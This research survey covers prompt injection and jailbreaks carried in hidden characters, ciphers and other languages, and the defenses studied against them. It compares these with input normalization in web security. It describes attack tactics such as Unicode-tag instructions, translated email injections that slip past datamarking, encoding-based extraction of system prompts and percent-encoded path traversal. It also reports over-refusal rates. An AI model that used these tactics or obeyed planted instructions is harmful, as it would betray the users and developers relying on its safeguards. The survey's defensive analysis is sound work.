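*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested instructions that people can't see. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The instruction was written either in zero-width characters standing for ones and zeros or in Unicode tags, an obsolete set of invisible characters that mirrors the ordinary alphabet. The table shows how often the models gave only the answer in the hidden instruction, with and without the ability to run code.

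| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The models could use code to decode the characters. But these averages include conditions in which the system prompt included a notice that the text contained a hidden instruction, and often directions for decoding it. With that help and the ability to run code, Claude Opus 4 followed 100% of the instructions in Unicode tags. Without either, no model followed more than 1.1%. The most realistic case for an agent is that it can run code but gets no help from the system prompt, since someone who plants text on a web page can't normally edit that prompt. In that case, the models followed between 0 and 11% of the instructions.

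Graves's study is mainly useful as a test of whether models can read invisible text. It can't show whether hiding the instructions made the models more likely to follow them, because Graves didn't test the same instructions in visible text. The hidden text was also in the user's own message, and a model that decodes an instruction there has some reason to follow it.

One of its comparisons does bear on resistance. When the hidden text included a command to ignore previous instructions, the success rate was 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 6.1% for GPT-5.2, down from 32.0% and 11.8% with neutral wording. The rates fell even though the command always came with full decoding help, while the neutral rates were averaged over all levels of help. These two models apparently decoded some of the attacks and then declined to follow them. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 43.7% to 59.6%, but the extra help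 could explain that.

#### Smaller tests

Other multilingual tests are too small to support strong conclusions. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), planted instructions succeeded in 5 of 16 trials in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. According to the study, these numbers don't support a comparison of languages.

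*AutoPI* (2026) reports one attack that a change of language may have helped. It tested an automated attacker on Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents encounter planted instructions while doing tasks such as banking or booking travel. In one travel scenario, the standard attacks failed but an instruction written entirely in French succeeded. The attacker tried many techniques and stopped at the first success in each scenario, so this result doesn't show that French works better in general.

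### LLMail-Inject

Real applications often add filters and other defenses to the model. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to defeat such defenses. Participants wrote emails for a simulated inbox. When the user asked an AI assistant to summarize recent emails or answer a question about them, the participant's email had to make the assistant send a message that the user hadn't requested. At the hardest level, that message also had to include a profit forecast from another email.

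The assistant ran on GPT-4o mini or Phi-3-medium, both released in 2024. Each level used spotlighting (explained below), one of three kinds of detector, or all of these defenses together. The detectors were a text classifier, a probe that checked for changes in a model's activations after the model read the emails, and a language model judge. Participants knew how the defenses worked. They could see whether each step of the attack had succeeded, but not the assistant's replies.

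Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions in two phases, 208,095 of them distinct. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase succeeded completely. The second phase had stronger defenses, and nobody defeated GPT-4o mini when all of them were in place.

#### Did obfuscated and multilingual emails do better?

Several of the most successful teams used translation or obfuscation, such as deliberate misspellings and odd spacing. One found that ending an email with instructions in another language worked very well against GPT-4o mini. Another reported that light misspelling significantly raised its success rate. A third found that simple attacks triggered the assistant more often, but complicated ones evaded detection better.

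These are the teams' own impressions and don't include success rates for the same email with and without the change of form. Teams usually combined such a change with other tactics, such as imitating the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The public dataset labels likely attacks as direct instructions, obfuscation or social engineering, but comparing success rates across those labels would be misleading because skilled teams may have saved obfuscation for the hardest levels.

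The contest provides some evidence of a trade-off between avoiding detection and controlling the model. Emails that the defenses flagged made the assistant call its email tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged emails. Some of this difference has other causes. Participants sent some harmless emails to probe the defenses, and every email in the spotlighting levels counted as unflagged.

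Changing the form of an instruction can get it past a detector that is less capable than the agent. Chang and colleagues point out that this doesn't always work, because a detector may reject text just for looking strange. Attackers also don't always need to disguise their instructions, since many of the successful emails in LLMail-Inject read like ordinary office messages. The first text classifier caught only 60.4% of the first-phase emails that triggered the tool, while the language model judge caught 99.4%.

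### Encoding untrusted text on purpose

In spotlighting, the developer changes the form of untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Hines and colleagues, at Microsoft, tested three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text.
- **Datamarking** puts a special symbol between all the words, so that "read this page" becomes "read^this^page".
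- **Encoding** converts the whole text to a form such as Base64.

In each case, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the altered text. The encoding marks the text as data throughout. It isn't meant to hide the text from the model, which still has to read it to do its job.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents with planted instructions to reply with a single keyword. Without spotlighting, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instructions roughly 50 to 60% of the time when summarizing the documents. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

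The results for encoding are less impressive than they look, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was bad at reading encoded text, as Wei and colleagues had also found, and a model can't obey instructions it can't read. Encoding also made it much worse at ordinary language tasks. GPT-4 did most of these tasks about as well with encoded text, so Hines and colleagues sensibly recommend encoding only for highly capable models, but their success rates for encoding come from the weaker model. Datamarking is better supported, since it didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on any of four benchmarks.

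#### Can an attacker get around it?

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can fake the end of the untrusted text. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random marker for every request. An attacker would have a 1 in 3.2 million (20⁵) chance of guessing a five-character marker drawn from 20 possible characters.

The choice of encoding matters too. If the system applies ROT13, an attacker can write the instruction in ROT13 first, and applying ROT13 again will turn it back into plain English. Base64 doesn't have this weakness, because it is very hard to write ordinary text that becomes a readable instruction when converted to Base64. Hines and colleagues call Base64 one-way, but this is incorrect, since anyone can decode it.

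Simple datamarking relies on the spaces between words, so it does nothing to text without spaces. Hines and colleagues foresaw this problem, and a top team in LLMail-Inject exploited it by translating its instructions into Japanese and Mandarin, which don't normally put spaces between words. The translation helped by avoiding the marks, so the attack's success is little evidence that GPT-4o mini was inherently more likely to follow injected instructions in Japanese. Placing the marks at random points within the text, as Hines and colleagues recommend, should fix this weakness.

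The contest gives a more realistic picture of datamarking than the original experiment, because people were actively trying to defeat it. This table shows the share of teams that eventually succeeded at the hardest level against GPT-4o mini:

| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting (datamarking and delimiters) | 52.9% |
| Activation probe | 44.0% |
| Language model judge | 31.8% |
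| All defenses together | 16.6% |

More than half the teams that tried the spotlighting level succeeded, though often only after many attempts. Almost no attacks on Phi-3 with spotlighting succeeded when the inbox was long. Abdelnabi and colleagues think the model may have failed to process the marked text properly, which would also have made it a poor email assistant.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of spotlighting that inserted a marker every eight characters. The researchers think it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to respond to it. The quality of summaries mostly held up. The researchers expected the method to work less well in some languages. If they are right about the mechanism, spotlighting succeeds for much the same reason that many of the altered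 attacks by Rall and colleagues failed: an instruction in an unusual form has less influence on the model.

Later results for "spotlighting" may concern a different version of the defense. *RAISED* (2026), like AgentDojo, tested only delimiting, which Hines and colleagues advise against, and LLMail-Inject tested datamarking. Neither result shows how well the Base64 version would protect a current model that reads Base64 fluently against determined attackers.

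### How much is due to form alone?

General weakness to prompt injection explains much more of the evidence than the form of the injected text does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly that prompt injection can only be contained, not solved.

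An attacker may also gain more from adapting the attack to the model than from using a standard encoding or translation. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to resist injection, followed 2% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that this rose to 96% when an automated search adapted the attacks to the model. The Base64 and Hindi tests above used fixed attacks, so they show that converting an existing attack usually weakens it, but not that the best possible attack in Hindi is weaker than the best one in English.

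Form seems to matter more in one neighboring case, the extraction of confidential system prompts. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) tested whether users could get models to reveal these prompts. Plain requests never worked on any prompt in the benchmark, but some requests for the text in another encoding or file format did. Because the success rate of plain requests was 0%, any change that had an effect could only raise it. Small changes in wording also affected the results, even when the meaning stayed the same. To isolate the effect of an encoding, researchers would have to compare encoded requests with several plain rewordings, not just one known to fail.

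## Can safety training close the gap?

Safety training can almost close the gap between English and other languages, at least on the requests that researchers usually test. In a 2026 test, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 0.5% of the harmful requests in English and 0.4% of the translated ones, averaged over about 60 languages. There is much less evidence on ciphers, and training that protects a model against familiar jailbreaks doesn't necessarily protect it against new ones.

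### Adding more languages to the training data

If refusal fails because safety training leaves out some forms of text, the obvious remedy is to add those forms to the training data. For languages, the main obstacle is a shortage of data. Native speakers who can write harmful prompts are expensive to recruit, and AI models often refuse to translate such prompts. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), only a few papers report training experiments with multilingual safety data.

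In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated multilingual safety training data automatically. A model replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labeled blanks, translates the rest, and fills the blanks in the new language. Some fillers make the prompt harmful, including local groups and events that a translated English prompt would not mention. Others make it harmless, which gives a request with the same structure that a model should answer. The researchers made about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones. They report that training on this data made models more resistant to attack and reduced over-refusal in multilingual tests.

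They also tested existing open models on 200 other requests in 60 languages. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns cover requests surrounded by jailbreak text.

| Model | Harmful answered, English | Harmful answered, translated | Harmless refused | Harmful answered, with jailbreak | Harmless refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | <0.1 | 31.1 |
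| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 26.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 31.8 | 5.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 8.7 |

Olmo answered none of the English requests but 13.7% of the translated ones, so a developer who tested it only in English would have missed this problem. Such a gap isn't inevitable in an open model of about this size, since Qwen3.5 didn't have one. Llama did worst in English, as Grok did on the MultiJail prompts.

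The two versions of Apertus, a Swiss model, suggest a trade-off. The newer one answered far fewer translated harmful requests, but it refused two and a half times as many harmless ones, and jailbreaks still worked on it about a quarter of the time. A new version of a model changes many things at once, so safety training may not account for all of the differences between the two.

As with ciphers, a model can look safe in these tests because it can't use the language. In an extreme case from *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa before any safety tuning, but a judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts, and it often failed to engage with the Hausa text at all. Training it to write good Hausa could only have lowered its refusal rate, even if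 the training also taught it to refuse for the right reasons.

### Languages and ciphers left out of training

No developer can train on every language equally, and whether safety training carries over to other languages seems to depend on the method. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), the training set included only four of the ten test languages. Existing methods mostly helped high-resource languages or those in the training set, and left Swahili and Javanese poorly protected. The paper's own method uses the model's safe behavior in high-resource languages to train it in others, and it also worked in low-resource languages outside the training set.

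Methods other than retraining can also restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues restored many by steering a model's activations, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) did so with a small direct change to the model's weights. The edit lowered attack success rates most in low-resource languages and small models, although the researchers computed it without any of the translated test prompts. It usually worked best when combined with safety training.

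Training a model to imitate a safer model's refusals can make it less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, when they trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini.

Ciphers are harder to cover with safety training than languages because an attacker can invent a new cipher at any time. After extra training on some invented language games, Llama 3.1 70B still failed in games left out of that training.

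### Can training in English be enough?

Training in English alone has worked well in other languages for one safety behavior, avoiding insults and threats when continuing a piece of text. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models to do this with direct preference optimization, which gives a model pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more probable. All 24,576 pairs were in English.

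They then had each model write 25 continuations of each test prompt in 17 languages. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models may have improved less because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters. The text also became less fluent by an automatic measure and usually less varied.

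Li and colleagues traced the effect to neurons that respond to toxic prompts in many languages and promote toxic words in those languages. Training in English made these neurons less active, which also reduced toxicity in the other languages. The transfer was stronger for languages where the model could more reliably match a sentence to its English translation. In mGPT, it was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech.

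This result doesn't extend to refusal. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found limited transfer for refusing malicious requests, even to Chinese. This may be because a model can avoid toxic text by suppressing certain words as it writes, but to refuse a request it has to recognize a harmful purpose before it starts writing. The study also covered only the 17 languages that the toxicity scorer supported, which favors languages with plenty of data. The models are all from 2024 or earlier.

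### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

Most safety training uses written rules only to decide which responses to reward. The model never sees the rules and has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used it for o1 and its other early reasoning models. The training has five steps:

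1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it test prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and collect its reasoning and its answers.
3. Use a second model, which can see the rules, to filter out poor examples.
4. Delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples. The reasoning still refers to the rules, so the model has to learn them in order to reproduce it.
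5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores new answers against the rules.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a ROT13 request for an adult website payment method that the police couldn't trace. In plain English, the user also told o1 to answer without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request into English letter by letter. It then considered OpenAI's policy on helping people break the law, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused in one sentence.

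Rivasseau observed this pattern in later reasoning models, and it means o1's safety training didn't need to cover ROT13. Reasoning may help less with languages, because a model that reads Swahili fluently doesn't need to translate a request into English before answering it.

However, one refusal doesn't show how often the method works. OpenAI claims "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training. But in the announcement it doesn't give a success rate for encoded or translated requests, or say whether the training prompts included ROT13. It does report that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, though all four models are now old.

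In the o1 system card, OpenAI makes a narrower claim, about performance on "known jailbreaks". In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi was impressed by the results but noted that those jailbreaks targeted models that didn't reason about rules, and expected new ones aimed at the reasoning itself.

#### Later work on reasoning

Reasoning ability alone doesn't make a model safer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that after training on harmless math or programming problems, reasoning models sometimes justified complying with harmful requests, for example by assuming without evidence that the user had a good reason for asking. A model that decodes a cipher perfectly could still make this mistake.

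The method is also less reliable when developers use it to pass safety from one model to another. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small open models on safety reasoning written by seven stronger ones. A larger or safer teacher didn't consistently produce a safer student. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers similar to those they would have given before the training.

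OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment and released it openly, which makes it a useful test of reasoning in low-resource languages. In the 60-language test by Neuwinger and colleagues, it answered only 0.4% of the translated harmful requests. But *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) found that the model could easily be led to produce harmful and inaccurate content in Hausa, and that polite or grateful wording seemed to relax its safeguards.

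These results can both be right. Inuwa-Dutse was looking for individual failures, and a model with a low average failure rate will still fail sometimes. Some of the failures were also errors of fact or cultural insensitivity, which a test of refusal wouldn't count. The 60-language test may also have missed some failures, because its judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, is another OpenAI model and may share GPT-OSS-20B's blind spots.

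If safety reasoning does weaken outside English, part of the cause may be the language of the training examples. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* notes that reasoning models tend to reason in the language of the prompt. A model trained on safety reasoning only in English then has to do it in another language when the prompt isn't in English. The article proposes translating the reasoning in the training examples as well as the prompts. It reports results consistent with this explanation, but calls the explanation an interpretation.

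### Drawing out what the model already knows

Safety training might also fail because the model doesn't use what it knows. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 harmless examples and 5,000 harmful requests paired with short refusals. Then they attacked it in ways the training hadn't covered, sampled several answers to each request, and counted an attack as failed if at least one answer was safe.

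The table shows attack success rates in percent. The last column is for the same model after a different kind of training, described below.

| Attack | Refusal training, one answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 | Reasoning training, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| SelfCipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
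| Rewording | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge to recognize these attacks, but that refusal training doesn't consistently make it use that knowledge. Short refusals are easy to learn, and the model may learn to give them in response to superficial features of a request rather than its meaning.

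The improvement is real, but the scoring is generous because one safe answer out of eight is enough. With enough samples, a model that refuses at random will eventually give a safe answer to almost anything. The unsafe rates fell more slowly than random refusal would predict, though. If each answer to a SelfCipher request had an independent 58% chance of being unsafe, all eight would be unsafe only about 1.3% of the time (0.58⁸). The actual figure was 34%, so the model must have almost never refused many of the requests.

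The same randomness also helps attackers, because a user who can ask eight times needs only one unsafe answer. A model passes this test if any of its sampled answers is safe. Best-of-several sampling therefore shows whether a model can produce a safe answer, but it works as a defense only if the developer can pick out that answer before the user sees anything.

To close the gap, Pathmanathan and Huang have the model write eight answers, then compare its activations for each one with those of the same model before safety training. Activations for unsafe answers tend to be closer to the earlier model's, so the system returns the answer whose activations differ most. This method cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful prompts. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on grade-school math and 11.4% on part of MMLU, which is more than the "minimal" loss the paper describes.

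#### Does this help with ciphers?

SelfCipher is the version of CipherChat that describes the conversation as enciphered but leaves every message in ordinary language. The SelfCipher results therefore show that models can learn to resist that framing, but leave open how they would handle a real cipher.

The 58% rate also overstates the weakness of ordinary safety training. SelfCipher had a 0% success rate against Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained on far more data. But more of the same simple refusal data didn't help. When Wang and colleagues increased the harmful examples from 800 to 5,000, SelfCipher's success rate rose from 50% to 58% against their 8B model and stayed at about 95% against the 70B version.

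Their alternative resembles deliberative alignment. GPT-4o writes step-by-step reasoning about each harmful request, following guidelines on what to consider. The researchers discard examples with poor reasoning or no refusal, remove the guidelines, and train on the rest. This reduced SelfCipher's success rate to 0% on both model sizes, but persuasion still worked 44% of the time on the smaller model and 38% on the larger.

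In a further experiment, PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewriting a request until it works, succeeded 58% of the time against the 70B model with reasoning training. The researchers read the successful attempts and saw that most of them used invented roles or scenarios. They added a guideline about this to the prompt, and the rate fell to 4%. They could write that guideline only because they had seen which attacks worked.

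### Over-refusal and computing costs

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing a lot. In the 60-language test, GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless requests, and 56.0% when they had jailbreak text around them. The true rate of over-refusal is probably lower, because fluent speakers with safety expertise agreed that these requests were harmless only 65% of the time. But Qwen3.5 refused just 3.5% of the same requests without answering more of the harmful ones, so most of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals seem to have been unnecessary for safety.

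Training for reasoning doesn't have to cause much over-refusal. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 95% for avoiding over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It scored 92% after the reasoning training by Wang and colleagues, compared with 80% after an existing method that alters the model's internal representations. However, XSTest is in plain English, so a model could do well on it and still refuse harmless text in Base64 or ROT13. Maskey and colleagues also count even declining to decipher a harmful request as over-refusal, which XSTest doesn't test.

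Safety reasoning also uses computing power on every request, including the great majority that are harmless. Writing eight answers and keeping one takes about eight times as much computation as writing one. The training itself can be done with only about 1,000 examples, as Wang, Tu and colleagues do in *STAR-1*.

Reasoning can also create new risks. Cao, Xu and colleagues train models to draft an answer in their reasoning and then judge whether it is safe to show. This should suit coded requests, because a harmful draft may be easier to recognize than the coded request. But the draft may contain the dangerous information, so the developer has to keep it hidden. Wang, Tang and colleagues warn in *More Thinking, Less Talking* that visible safety reasoning can leak harmful content and reveal to attackers how a model decides. They try to train models to gain the benefits of reasoning without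 writing it out.

### New attacks and new combinations

Attackers can combine methods that a model resists separately. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report that combining techniques raised the attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B to 71.4%, from 14.3% with a single technique. They suggest that handling several demands at once leaves the model with less capacity to reason about safety.

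The evidence is weaker than these percentages make it look. They represent one and five of seven categories of harm, and the paper doesn't say how many of the ten prompts in a category had to succeed for it to count. With only seven categories, the difference could be due to chance. Two techniques together did as well as all three, so the results don't show a steady increase with complexity. The study also combined ways of framing a request in ordinary language, not encodings, ciphers or translations.

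Still, the concern is reasonable, and GPT-4's 2024 results on scrambled Hindi are better evidence for it. Testing every combination in advance isn't practical, because twenty transformations can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an attacker can also vary the order or invent new ones.

A model may also resist a known jailbreak because it recognizes the jailbreak text rather than the harmful request inside. Qwen3.5 refused 3.5% of harmless requests on their own and 31.1% when the same requests were wrapped in jailbreak text, so it apparently treats that text as a warning sign. This helps against known jailbreaks, but a new one might not contain anything the model recognizes. Meta SecAlign had a similar problem with prompt injection once an automated search adapted the attacks to it.

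To find out whether safety training generalizes, researchers need to leave whole families of transformations out of the training data and then test on them, using a model that can read them well. The test should also include harmless requests in the same forms, because otherwise a model that refuses everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

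## What does normalizing input first mean in web security?

In web security, normalizing input first means converting it to the form the application will use, checking that form, and then using exactly what passed the check. Web developers need this because a web address can express the same file name in many ways. Normalization reduces the number of forms a check has to recognize, whereas safety training tries to make a model refuse a harmful request in every form it can read.

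### Why the order matters

Some characters have special meanings in a web address, such as the slash, which separates folders. *RFC 3986 URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005) defines percent-encoding, which replaces a character with a percent sign and the character's number in hexadecimal. A space becomes %20, a period %2e, a slash %2f and the percent sign itself %25.

Suppose a server should share only the files in one folder. In a file path, ".." means the folder above, so a request containing "../" could reach files outside that folder. The developer adds a filter that rejects any request containing "../". An attacker can write the same three characters as %2e%2e%2f, and the filter will miss them if it runs before the server decodes the request.

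Encoding the percent signs as well gives %252e%252e%252f. One round of decoding turns this into %2e%2e%2f, and a second turns it into "../". The table shows what happens to each version when the server performs the same steps in different orders.

| What the server does | ../ | %2e%2e%2f | %252e%252e%252f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, decode, open the file | Blocked | Gets through | No such file |
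| Decode, check, open the file | Blocked | Blocked | No such file |
| Decode, check, decode again, open the file | Blocked | Blocked | Gets through |

"No such file" is a safe result. The server looks for a file whose name really contains percent signs and doesn't find one.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses that includes both mistakes. *CWE-180* covers checking input before normalizing it, which is usually called canonicalizing in web security. *CWE-174* covers decoding the same input twice, which can defeat any protection that runs between the two decodings.

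Normalization can involve more than decoding. In an example from CWE-180, a program accepts any path that begins with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes this test but leads to "/", the system's top folder. The corrected program first works out where the path leads, then checks that location and returns it for later use. If it returned the original text, a later step would have to interpret the path again and might do so differently.

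Cleaning up input after the check is also dangerous. MITRE's *CWE-179* gives the example of a script that rejects folder names containing ".." and then deletes every "~". An attacker submits ".~.", which passes the check and becomes ".." when the script removes the "~".

Decoding can also come too early. Berners-Lee requires programs to split an address into its parts before decoding them. Suppose a music site has a page at /artists/AC%2FDC. A server that splits the address before decoding it gets the single name "AC/DC", while one that decodes first splits the name into "AC" and "DC". The safe order is to split the address, decode each part, check the result and then use it.

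### Microsoft's web server

Microsoft's web server, IIS, had a flaw of this kind in 2000. IIS refused requests containing a plain "../" but let them through when an attacker encoded the path with certain Unicode characters, according to *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000) by CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates responses to software flaws. Microsoft (2000) attributed the problem to a "canonicalization error" and warned that a website visitor could run programs on the server and change or delete its files. The attacker could reach only the drive that held the website, with the permissions of an ordinary local user.

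The attack used a quirk of UTF-8, the most common way to store Unicode text as bytes. UTF-8 stores a period as the single byte 2E, but the same number padded with zeros also fits its two-byte pattern, as C0 AE. The standard forbids these overlong sequences, but a decoder that doesn't check for them will still turn C0 AE into a period. *RFC 3629 UTF-8* (Yergeau, 2003) gives the example of a program that blocks the bytes 2F 2E 2E 2F, which spell "/../", but accepts 2F C0 AE 2E 2F.

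Checking at the wrong time was only part of the problem. Bailiff (2000), in *IIS %c1%1c remote command execution*, quotes a post in which Florian Weimer also blamed the poor UTF-8 decoder. Microsoft's patch made the server treat the malformed address as invalid, which is safer than guessing what the sender meant.

Seven months later, Microsoft patched a double-decoding flaw in the same server. When a visitor asked IIS to run a program, the server decoded the request, checked the result and then unnecessarily decoded it again, as CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) explains. Microsoft (2001) fixed this by moving the security checks to after all the decoding.

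In September 2001, the Nimda worm tried to exploit both flaws as it spread, according to CERT/CC (2001). Microsoft had released patches for both flaws months earlier, but they protected only the servers whose owners had installed them. Microsoft's *Overlong UTF-8 escapes bite* (2008) describes the overlong UTF-8 bug reappearing in Apache Tomcat, another web server, eight years after the original.

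### When does the rule work?

Normalizing input first works only if the developer knows every decoder that will act on the input. Web developers can usually know this because they choose what their software decodes, but a language model may decode forms of input that its developer never listed. Even on the web, a later component can add a decoding step that nobody intended. MITRE warns that a program may assume the wrong encoding for unlabeled text and treat ordinary characters as special ones.

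Each input also needs one defined result, which malformed text often lacks. A bug report about *net/url* (2021), the Go programming language's web-address library, gives the example of %%32%65. The URL standard that browsers follow decodes this to %2e, but Go reported an error. Either behavior could be safe if the whole system shared it. The danger comes from using one library for the check and another for the application.

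Running the normalizer a second time must not change anything. If n is the normalizer, then for every input x,

n(n(x)) = n(x)

Mathematicians call this property idempotence. Spotify, the music-streaming company, had some of its users' accounts hijacked because its username normalizer lacked it. The normalizer was supposed to treat "BigBird" and "bigbird" as the same name. In the company's example, an attacker could take over the account "bigbird" in four steps:

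1. The attacker registers the name ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, in small raised capitals. The system normalizes it once, to "BIGBIRD", and finds that nobody has that name.
2. The attacker asks for a password reset. The system again normalizes the name once and sends the link to the attacker's own email address.
3. The attacker opens the link and chooses a password. This time the system normalizes "BIGBIRD" again, which gives "bigbird".
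4. The system changes the password of the existing "bigbird" account, and the attacker logs in.

The normalizer was idempotent for the characters in Unicode 3.2, the version it was designed for, but the raised capitals came from a later version. The normalizer originally rejected such characters with an error, until an upgrade to the Python programming language removed that protection without anyone at Spotify noticing. Spotify fixed this by running the normalizer twice and rejecting any name that changed the second time. Van Kesteren (2023), an editor of the browsers' URL standard, argues that the standard should keep idempotence as a goal because software without it has a history of security problems.

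Percent-decoding isn't idempotent, since %252e becomes %2e the first time and a period the second. Decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing is idempotent, and it always ends because each replacement turns three characters into one, but it can turn one file's name into another's. For example, a file called "report%20.txt" has the address "report%2520.txt". Decoding once gives the right name, but repeated decoding gives "report .txt", which is a different file. For this reason, Berners-Lee forbids decoding the same string more than once.

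Berners-Lee's rules for comparing addresses avoid the problem by decoding only letters, digits and four punctuation marks that never have a special meaning. They leave %25, the code for a percent sign, as it is, so decoding a valid address can't create a new percent-code, and a second pass has no effect.

#### Two readings of the same text

The check and the application must also interpret the normalized text in the same way. For example, a computer uses the internet address 127.0.0.1 to refer to itself, but many programs also accept 127.1 or the single number 2130706433, which is 127 × 2²⁴ + 1. A filter that looks only for 127.0.0.1 will miss the other two. Berners-Lee recommends converting the address to a number and checking that.

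But even converting to a number is only safe if both programs convert the same way. Some programs treat a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so they read 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1, while others read it as 10.0.0.1. 8.0.0.1 is a public address, but 10.0.0.1 is in a range reserved for private networks. If the filter uses octal and the application doesn't, an attacker may be able to reach a private machine.

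Developers still make this mistake. In October 2026, the vulnerability database GCVE listed a flaw in Hono, a framework for building web applications. Hono's router used the encoded path to decide which security checks to run, but the part that served files decoded the path further. An attacker could use a malformed path to get files without passing the login check. Radical Notion's *CWE-174* lists a similar mismatch from November 2026 in a plug-in for Fastify, another web framework.

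### Keeping data apart from commands

Normalization makes a check more reliable, but it doesn't stop an application from treating someone's data as a command. Web developers use escaping and parameterized queries for that. Suppose a website looks up customers with a command in SQL, the standard language for databases, and puts the customer's name between apostrophes:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Ann'

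If a customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe in the name ends the quotation early, and the database reads "Brien" as part of the command. In an SQL injection attack, someone does this on purpose to add their own commands. The table shows what each method does with the name.

| Method | Treatment of the name | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | O%27Brien becomes O'Brien | The check and the application use the same text |
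| Escaping | O'Brien becomes O''Brien | The database reads the apostrophe as part of the name |
| Parameterized query | O'Brien goes to the database separately from the command | The database never reads the name as a command |

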